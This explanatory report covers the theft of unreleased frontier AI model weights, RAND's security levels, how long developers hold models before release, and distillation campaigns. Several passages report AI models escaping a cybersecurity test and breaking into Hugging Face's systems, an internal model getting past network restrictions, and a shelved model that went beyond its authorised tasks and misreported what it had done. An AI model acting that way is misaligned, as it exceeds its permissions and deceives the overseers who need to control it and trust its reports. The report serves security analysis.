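# Theft of unreleased and internally deployed frontier AI models

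## What is an unreleased model, and what counts as stealing one?

An unreleased AI model is one that the public cannot use. Its developer may still be training or testing it, using it inside the company, or sharing it with a few selected partners. Models that later go on sale spend weeks or months unreleased, and some are never released. Governments and security researchers have begun to ask what would happen if somebody stole a model during that time. They focus mostly on one component, the weights.

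A model's weights are the numbers that are set during training. To run a language model, software converts text into numbers, multiplies them by large grids of weights in a long series of steps, and calculates a probability for each fragment of text (each "token") that might come next. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the predictions become good. The finished model's knowledge and abilities are stored in its weights, and anyone with access to the weights file can copy it like any other, although for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) the file takes up terabytes.

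*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a thief would want this file above all others. It contains the results of everything expensive about developing a model: the data, the improvements in method, and the computing, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids those expenses and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief might be able to infer the architecture, which is the layout of the chain of arithmetic, from the structure of the weights.

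### One model, from first training run to release

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse requests. During pre-training, the developer's systems save checkpoints. These are copies of the weights at one moment, sometimes with the data needed to resume training, so there are files worth stealing well before the run ends.

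Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, reasons at length and declines harmful requests. At this stage, staff also make other versions for their own purposes. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, lists several, including helpful-only models, which follow instructions and have no built-in refusals, and "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. Some versions get extra training on, for example, biological data, so that the company can learn the most that an abuser might get out of the model. Others are only for internal workflows and will never be sold.

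Internal deployment starts once a version is useful. Employees write code or run research with it, and the company wraps it in a harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. For example, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes a coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data and uses only internally. A thief at this stage could find both a working model and the harness that makes it productive.

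Safety testers often work with safeguards switched off because they want to know the most a model can do. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident gave outsiders an unusual look at a laboratory's unreleased models. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that three models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's latest product, and the other two were unreleased. OpenAI described one of the unreleased models as more capable than Sol. The source said the other was misaligned (its behaviour departed from what its makers intended) and that OpenAI had left out some of its usual training techniques.

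The next stage is restricted release, in which a developer opens a model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The developer can keep the weights on servers it controls and have partners send queries to them. It can also let a partner run the model independently, which RAND calls on-premises deployment. The partner then has the weights too, so a thief could steal them from either organisation.

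When a developer releases a model by selling access to it, the weights stay secret and worth stealing, but anyone can now query the model and collect its answers. Theft of the weights stops being a concern only if the developer publishes them for download, because guarding particular copies then has no value.

"Unreleased" and "internally deployed" therefore overlap but don't mean the same thing. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also includes in its inventory in-house versions of public models, if they have greater capabilities, wider access to company systems or weaker safety filters. A company can sell a model while keeping a more dangerous version of it in-house.

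### Four acts that people call theft

Copying a model's weights is the clearest case of theft. The thief can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't read logs of its use or close the thief's account. Further training can remove the model's refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, compares a stolen model to one whose weights are public, but potentially without any of the mitigations a developer can build in before publishing. It adds that a thief would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies towards caution.

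Using a model without permission is different from stealing it. On the day Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its partners, an unauthorised group reached the model through a third-party contractor's access. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Intruders can do real harm while they have access, and they keep any answers they got, but the developer can cut off their access and leave them without the model. Similarly, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that using clever prompts to get past a model's refusals may produce unsafe behaviour for a while but does not give the user an unconstrained copy.

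The word "stealing" causes most confusion when applied to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that in July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, applied the word to Chinese companies that had distilled American models. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) described a flaw in OpenAI's software that let researchers move a model's reasoning traces to another model, which might make distillation cheaper. No weights leave the developer in either case. The distiller gets a lasting model, but it has different weights and only part of the original's ability. Even specialists have not settled on whether to call this stealing, and RAND includes distillation in its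 list of 38 ways to attack weights because it counts mimicry as well as copying.

The last category is code and research secrets. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming application. Such losses can have lasting effects, and some may matter more than the loss of any one model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), contrasts the immediate, usable capability of stolen weights with the "generative advantage" of a stolen training method, which a rival can apply to successive generations of models. But using the method requires chips, data and good engineers, and someone without them can do little with the secret except sell it. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods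 used to produce them.

Copying the weights is therefore the only one of these acts that lets a thief keep the developer's actual model permanently, outside the developer's control. The others can help a thief copy the weights (a stolen password may be the first step) or partly substitute for copying them.

### RAND's five security levels

People in this field rate how well a company guards its weights on a scale from the 2024 RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), and defined each security level (SL) by the class it should stop. The figures below are upper bounds for a single operation.

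| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy openings (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with fewer means but real access |
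| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state resources behind them |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

SL2 does not cover insider threats. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so SL4 protects against attacks that are routine for those states. RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

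Outside estimates mostly place the leading laboratories around the middle of this scale. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a cross-industry task force on SL5, estimated that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4 and that some were much lower. She called this her own estimate and said that nobody had stated it publicly. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at roughly SL3 and noted that Anthropic had published details of at least one control from the SL4 list. Companies say little about their own security in these terms, though Google claimed alignment with SL2 in its model card for Gemini 2.5.

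These estimates agree, but both are impressions that no audit has confirmed. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers commit to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Experts also disagree about the upper end of the scale. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A level also describes only one system, so a developer with good protection elsewhere can still lose the weights through one badly protected extra copy. "About SL3" is a reasonable guess for the leading developers. If it is right, they can probably stop a criminal gang but cannot count on stopping a determined intelligence service.

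### The record so far

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. No later case appears to have been reported in the news up to late October 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong* reports that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 gained unauthorised access to internal datasets and company credentials, but not that they stole frontier weights.

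"Confirmed" and "publicly documented" are important qualifiers in that statement. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the high-end state attacks they knew of had never become public, and such intruders usually go unnoticed for years. The lack of public cases is therefore decent evidence against clumsy thefts, but hardly any evidence against careful thefts by states, which are the ones people worry about most.

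The statement also seems to conflict with RAND's claim two years earlier that one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly in at least one known case and "arguably two". RAND was referring to Meta's LLaMA, which spread online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, known as "Miqu", whose leak Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. In both cases the developer had shared the model with selected users, and a copy spread beyond them. The two claims can both be true if theft is distinct from leakage. Bengio and colleagues write of weights getting out "through theft or leakage", and their statement about the record concerns theft. Nobody has confirmed a break-in that took a developer's weights, but people with permitted access, or others who got the weights through them, have leaked weights.

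The difference matters less to the developer than it may seem, because no one can recall the copies either way. Access to both models was restricted when copies got out, so they are the closest public precedents for the loss of an unreleased frontier model. Meta later committed to securing its unreleased frontier weights and limiting access to staff who need it for their jobs, as VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* noted.

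### The claim that unreleased models are the better target

The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, which predates the White House's AI Action Plan, argues that the United States has most to fear from the theft of its companies' unreleased "internal models", although public systems such as ChatGPT get the attention. It defines internal models as future products still in testing and specialised models that do AI research. The piece argues that China could use stolen models in military and cyber operations or to speed up its own AI development, and could distil them into smaller, cheaper models to get round American controls on chip exports. It also warns that Chinese hackers might come to know more about the most advanced American models than American national security officials do.

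Most of that list would apply to any stolen frontier model, including one already on sale, since its weights are just as secret and would be just as useful to an army or a hacker. In this account, an unreleased model differs mainly in being more advanced than anything available to the public.

According to an August 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, a country that steals models only after their release remains a fast follower. To reach the leading edge, it would have to steal internal models "hot off the GPU racks", before the months of testing and in-house use are over. On this view, the added benefit of stealing a model early is the head start, which depends on how long the developer would have held the model back. The commentary also argues that this period may lengthen, because a company whose model can speed up AI research has a strong reason not to sell it to competitors, and that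 some of the most capable systems may never be released.

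## How long do developers hold their best models before release?

The exposure window is the time between a model becoming worth stealing and its public release. For recent frontier models, the known part of this window ranges from about three weeks to three and a half months. GPT-4's lasted about six months, in 2022 and 2023. Most of these figures are minimums because developers seldom disclose when the window began.

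### When the window opens and closes

One could count the pre-release period from the first useful checkpoint, the end of training, or the day staff start using the model. The choice can change the length of the period a great deal, as it does for Claude Mythos Preview.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos, staff received a first early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the risk that it might damage the company's own systems. Restricted release followed 42 days later, on 7 April. It is less clear when training ended. In late March, Anthropic accidentally exposed draft announcements, and The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quoted a line from them saying that training had finished, but Anthropic told Fortune at the time that it was still training and testing the model. The wait between the end of training and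 restricted release may therefore have been several weeks or only a few days. The model was useful more than 42 days before restricted release, since Anthropic arranged the review after early signs during training that it would be very capable.

In principle, the window before release starts at the first useful checkpoint, because a thief can steal a model before the developer considers it finished. But outsiders almost never learn that date, and the value of an unfinished checkpoint is hard to estimate. First internal use is a more practical starting point, because developers sometimes publish that date and the model is good enough to work with by then. A window measured this way is a minimum, since a useful checkpoint may have existed earlier.

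It can also be unclear when the window closes. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. On 9 June 2026, 105 days after staff had started using Preview, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a public model of the same class, Fable 5. Its safeguards pass queries on some topics, including cybersecurity, to a weaker model. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got an upgrade from Preview to Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of those safeguards lifted. By 9 June, the window had therefore closed for a thief who wanted help with ordinary programming, but not for one who wanted to break into computer systems.

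### Which dates are known

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies and regulators. The guide puts GPT-4's internal period at roughly six months and says such periods have since shortened, giving GPT-5's three weeks of outside safety testing as the example. A footnote adds that three weeks is only the time that METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, had access before the launch. OpenAI's own staff may have had GPT-5 for much longer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that internal periods have shortened, because it compares all of GPT-4's period with only part of GPT-5's.

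The earliest firm date for GPT-6 Astra is 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described the results of internal evaluations from "the past few days". OpenAI released the model on 3 September, to selected organisations first and to paying users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). These dates are 27 days apart, but the real window was longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident in July, so partly trained copies already existed.

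The best recent evidence about Anthropic comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying how far AI speeds up the company's research. METR referred to Anthropic's internal models by codenames, which the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* listed. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, identified Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic opened it to all users on 9 November 2026, the day it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

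| Model | Earliest dated point in the window | Public release | Length | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 2023 | About six months | Delaney and colleagues give the duration; the start is inferred from it |
| GPT-5 | About mid-July 2025 | Early August 2025 | At least three weeks | Covers METR's access only; the start is inferred |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, first internal use | None; Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 | 42 days to restricted release, 105 to Fable 5 | Anthropic published the dates |
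| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026, internal evaluations under way | From 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days | Release date known; true start unknown |
| Model 3 (Fable 5.2) | August–September 2026, end of training | 9 November 2026 | Roughly 6 to 14 weeks | Release date known; start known only to within two months |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Before 28 September 2026, internal tests | None; OpenAI shelved it | Still open | Start unknown |

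Anthropic's recent pre-release periods overlap. It had already finished training Model 4 when it released Fable 5.2. A company that completes a model every month or two, and takes two or three months to release each one, always has at least one unreleased model that could be stolen.

Developers do not always release the strongest version of a model. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic later sold.

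### Models that never reach the public

Developers never release some models, including one from 2022 that METR came across at Anthropic. In August 2025, AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI would wait months to release a model that had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Companies now publicise what their unreleased models can do. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. She also wrote that a mathematician at Anthropic had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with help from an unreleased research version of Claude. A thief can learn from such announcements that a better model exists and roughly what it is good at.

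OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the plan. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had failed in some tests to disclose accurately what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. After a release is cancelled, the model's weights are still as useful to a thief as before, and the developer can keep using them as a starting point for further training.

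Retiring an unreleased model ends the period in which it can be stolen only if the developer deletes every copy. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated one of the unreleased models behind the Hugging Face attack, but a deactivated model's weights may still be in storage.

If a model has no release date, the period in which it is worth stealing effectively ends when the public can get something as good. Anthropic's 2022 model is presumably far behind today's products, so a thief would gain little from it. A thief would gain more from the current research models, but it is not clear how far ahead they are. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than anything they have released. thezvi compared Anthropic's Model 4 with Mythos 5.2 and judged the two reasonably close. Both accounts could be right,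 because Mills wrote two weeks after Mythos 5.2 came out and her sources may have had newer models in mind. Her sources were also anonymous, and many were worried about safety, so their "far more powerful" is a strong impression rather than a measurement.

### How much progress fits into a window

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single index of model capability. It estimates that the frontier advances 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, average progress is about 1.7 points in six weeks (42 ÷ 365 × 15), about 1 point in the 27 known days of Astra's window, about 4 points in the 105 days between Mythos Preview's first internal use and Fable 5, and about 7 points in six months.

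The 1.7-point gain from early theft is an average, and it understates the thief's lead while that lead lasts, because capability jumps when a developer finishes a better model rather than rising a little every day. Suppose a developer gains 15 points a year by building three models, each 5 points better than the last, and holds each one for six weeks before release. Somebody who steals a model at the start of those six weeks is 5 points ahead of the public until its release, then level with the public for about 11 weeks until there is a better model to steal. Averaged over the roughly 17 weeks between releases, the thief's lead comes to 1.7 points.

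The average is even more misleading when a new model is a large jump over its predecessor. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a bigger step than most of its earlier releases, and the gain was greatest in the skills most useful to an attacker. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous public model, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands" of vulnerabilities, according to Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and both come from the developer, but they suggest that six weeks with Mythos Preview would have given an attacker far more than six weeks of ordinary progress. A general index can also hide a jump in hacking ability because it combines hacking with many other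 skills.

The yearly rate may be too low. METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of Epoch's index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the whole frontier had sped up by that much, six weeks of progress would be about 3 points, though this is a crude calculation that applies one company's acceleration to every developer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives a reason to expect public data to understate progress. Someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, but that argument is hard to defend once unreleased models are included.

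For a rival developer, the public release date matters less than how long it would need to build an equivalent model itself. Graham expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities 6 to 18 months after Mythos Preview, which is between 7 and 22 points of progress at Epoch's rate. The lower end now looks more realistic, because OpenAI released Astra less than five months after Mythos Preview. OpenAI described Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A company with fewer chips and weaker researchers would take longer to build an equivalent model, so it would gain more from a theft.

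### What makes a window longer

Safety work is the best-documented cause of delays. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened its protections. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task) on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold and restarted it on 28 August. After an internal research model got past network restrictions, OpenAI paused again, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

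Pausing halfway through training increases the exposure to theft, because useful checkpoints sit on the developer's servers for longer. Delaying the start of training does not, because there is nothing to steal yet. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. This kind of delay is better for preventing theft, because the protection is in place before the weights exist.

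Developers can also hold a model back because it is expensive to run. In the leaked drafts, Anthropic described Mythos as "very expensive for us to serve" and planned to make it much more efficient before any general release. The company called the documents early drafts, so they show what it was considering, not necessarily what determined the timing. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Graham added that the company had never formally planned to make that version generally available, so at least part of the wait was not a postponed launch.

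A developer may also keep a model to itself because it helps with AI research, or because rivals could distil it once it is public. The research incentive has probably grown since AI Frontiers described it in August 2025. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They had reported about half that gain a few months earlier, when using Mythos 5. These are self-reports from interviews and informal polls, so the true gain may be much smaller.

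In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk, on the grounds that the information could speed up other developers. But no company appears to have said that it delayed releasing a model for this reason, and Anthropic released a variant of Model 3 within about three months of finishing it.

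### What makes a window shorter

Competition and the need for revenue push developers to release models sooner. The evidence for this is mostly circumstantial, since developers don't announce that they cut safety tests short to beat a rival. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to just over 40 organisations, Axios reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small set of companies. A developer with a rival that close cannot hold a model for a year and expect it still to be the best on the market. Anthropic was selling Fable 5 nine weeks after the restricted release of Mythos Preview.

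Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 is more direct evidence. To release the model "both safely and quickly", the company set the safeguards to err on the side of caution, knowing that they would sometimes block harmless requests. It accepted a slightly worse product rather than wait for more precise filters.

Investors add to the pressure. In March 2026 The Decoder expected both companies to time their strongest releases to suit their planned stock-market listings, and Anthropic has since gone public. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. This doesn't prove that money has set any particular release date, but a listed company would have to explain why it isn't selling an expensive model.

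That pressure would weaken if companies could earn money from a model without releasing it. According to Mills, people inside and outside the two companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. One option is to sell scientific or business products built on the models while keeping the models in-house. Customers would pay for the results, so the developer would lose its main commercial reason to release the model. It could then keep the weights secret, and the model ahead of anything public, for as long as the model was useful.

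## Why can rivals not copy an unreleased model from its outputs, and what is that worth to a thief?

Rivals can distil a model, or copy its abilities from its outputs, only if they can query it. Outsiders cannot do this while a developer keeps the model in-house, so a rival that wants the same abilities must steal the weights or build an equivalent model. An early theft is therefore worth more than a late one. How much more depends on how quickly rivals catch up with a model once it is on sale, and how much of that progress comes from distillation.

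### How distillation works

The distiller writes prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as programming, and sends them to another company's model, the "teacher". After discarding the bad answers, the distiller trains its own model, the "student", on the rest. Given a prompt, the student predicts the answer one token at a time, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's answer more probable. Pre-training has normally already given the student the language and many facts, so it mostly learns how the teacher tackles a task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that the result depends partly on how many outputs the distiller can get and how much computing power it has.

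The original distillation method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, needs more than the teacher's text. The student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher calculates for every possible next token. Suppose the teacher is continuing the sentence "Take the tablets with" and gives "food" 60%, "water" 30% and "milk" 2%. A distiller who has only the text sees one word, perhaps "food", and can't tell that "water" was the second most likely.

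If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), the 2015 method trains the student to minimise −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over the whole vocabulary. Training on text minimises −log q(y), where y is the single token the teacher produced. The two losses are equal on average, so a distiller could estimate the teacher's probabilities by asking the same question thousands of times, but it would probably learn more by spending the money on new questions.

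Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, explained in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the 2015 method can't be used through an API. An API is the interface through which customers' software queries a model, and it doesn't expose the information the method needs. *DistillGuard* (2026) also describes API distillation as limited to the model's output. It cites one partial exception, a 2024 study that extracted the projection layers of some commercial models through queries, but those layers are only a small part of the weights.

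Training on a teacher's text rather than on the scores behind its probabilities affects what the student learns. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers trained teachers on the questions of standard tests and then distilled them using unrelated material. The students improved on a science test even when they trained only on number sequences generated by the teacher. The researchers also gave teachers a hidden trigger that made them refuse requests. Students picked up this behaviour only weakly from text, but much more strongly from the scores. Someone who distils a model from text alone therefore reproduces some of its properties and not others, and may not know which.

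A thief with the weights can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token. Besides running the stolen model, the thief can use these probabilities to train smaller, cheaper models to imitate it. This method works better than any available to paying customers.

Distillers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer, because it shows a student model how to work through a problem. Developers usually hide this reasoning, so distillers try to get the model to reconstruct it.

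Distillation requires a supply of the model's answers. Developers publish some outputs from their unreleased models, such as OpenAI's mathematical solutions, but a few hundred answers in one field are far fewer than the millions of exchanges that distillers have collected from models on sale.

### The campaigns against released models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step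 by step.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If that is typical, rivals start distilling a new model almost as soon as it is released.

The US government took up the accusation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo accusing mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He named no companies in the memo (Defense One, 2026), but in July he claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Nusca, 2026). Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5 went on sale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as a plausible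 length for a new training run, so if Moonshot did use Fable's outputs, they probably shaped only the later stages of K3's training. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists many of the models that the agencies say these companies targeted from late 2024 onwards, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. All of the listed models were already available to customers. CyberScoop's *Feds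 accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", though SecureWorld noted that they gave no direct evidence of state direction.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. According to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), it called the accusation baseless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of double standards. The claim about American companies has some support. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from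 Chinese ones, and that Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly". The Nvidia example is only loosely comparable, because the Chinese models it used have public weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic generally forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs.

Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, but it has an interest in the outcome and did not publish the underlying data. Chinese companies probably did collect outputs on a large scale, but it is much less certain how much this improved their models.

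### How much a distiller gets

Lambert thinks the benefit is real but "very jagged". A company that cannot train a particular skill itself can gain a great deal from a small amount of the right data. But he expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. He estimated that the other two campaigns, by Moonshot and MiniMax, collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought this was enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. His own team used 20 billion tokens of comparable data for its Olmo 3 model.

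Lambert also gave two reasons not to judge the effect by volume. First, researchers have often found that training on a stronger model's answers makes the student model worse, so working out how to use them is a research problem. Second, the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate the attempts that are rewarded, and generating them takes most of the computation. Another company's outputs can be used as tasks or to grade the attempts, but the distiller still has to do the training. He concluded that distillation was not a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training, and that its effect on their lag would be hard to measure.

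Epoch AI reached a slightly more favourable estimate. It examined smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion parameters (individual weights) scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3%, but 62.1% against 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation could cut a company's computing costs severalfold for a broad range of skills, and by much more for a narrow one. It doubted that this would make up for having a tenth of a competitor's computing power.

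These estimates are hard to reconcile with the agencies' word "core". Press accounts of the advisory describe in detail what the companies took, but report no measurement of how much it improved their models. The White House's April memo was more modest. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, Kratsios said the distillers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models and instead made similar ones to sell at a lower price.

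Kimi K3 fits that description, whatever Moonshot trained it on. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It did much worse at hacking, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the British and American government institutes that test AI models. In a test that used 41 real flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

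The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offered distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of hacking and learn little about it. The testers had switched those safeguards off in the American models. This explanation is an inference, and Moonshot, Kimi's developer, may instead have put less work into hacking. But if it is right, rivals can copy from outputs only the abilities that a developer is willing to sell, while a thief who steals the weights also gets those that the safeguards block.

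### The months a theft saves

A simple calculation gives a rough value for early theft, in months saved. Let w be the number of months until release, d the months a rival needs after release to catch up without stealing, and t the months a thief needs to get the stolen weights running. If the thief steals the model on release day, it can use the model after t months instead of d, which saves d − t months. If it steals the model w months earlier, it can still use the model after t months, but catching up without theft would have taken w + d, so it saves w + d − t. Stealing the model before release therefore saves an extra w months.

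For recent models, w has ranged from roughly 1.5 to 6 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in May 2026 that the best models with public weights had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, which gives a rough figure for d. The table below assumes that t is one month, and also shows the result if d is eight months.

| When the theft happens | Time saved if d = 4 | Time saved if d = 8 |
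|---|---|---|
| On release day | 3 months | 7 months |
| Six weeks before release (w = 1.5) | 4.5 months | 8.5 months |
| Six months before release (w = 6) | 9 months | 13 months |

If rivals take four months to catch up with a released model and a thief needs a month to run the stolen weights, stealing the model six weeks before release saves one and a half times as much time as stealing it on release day, and stealing it six months before saves three times as much. If rivals are slower to catch up, theft saves more time in every case, but a smaller share of the saving comes from stealing the model before release. Theft saves less time after release, and it saves none at three months because the thief could catch up in another month anyway.

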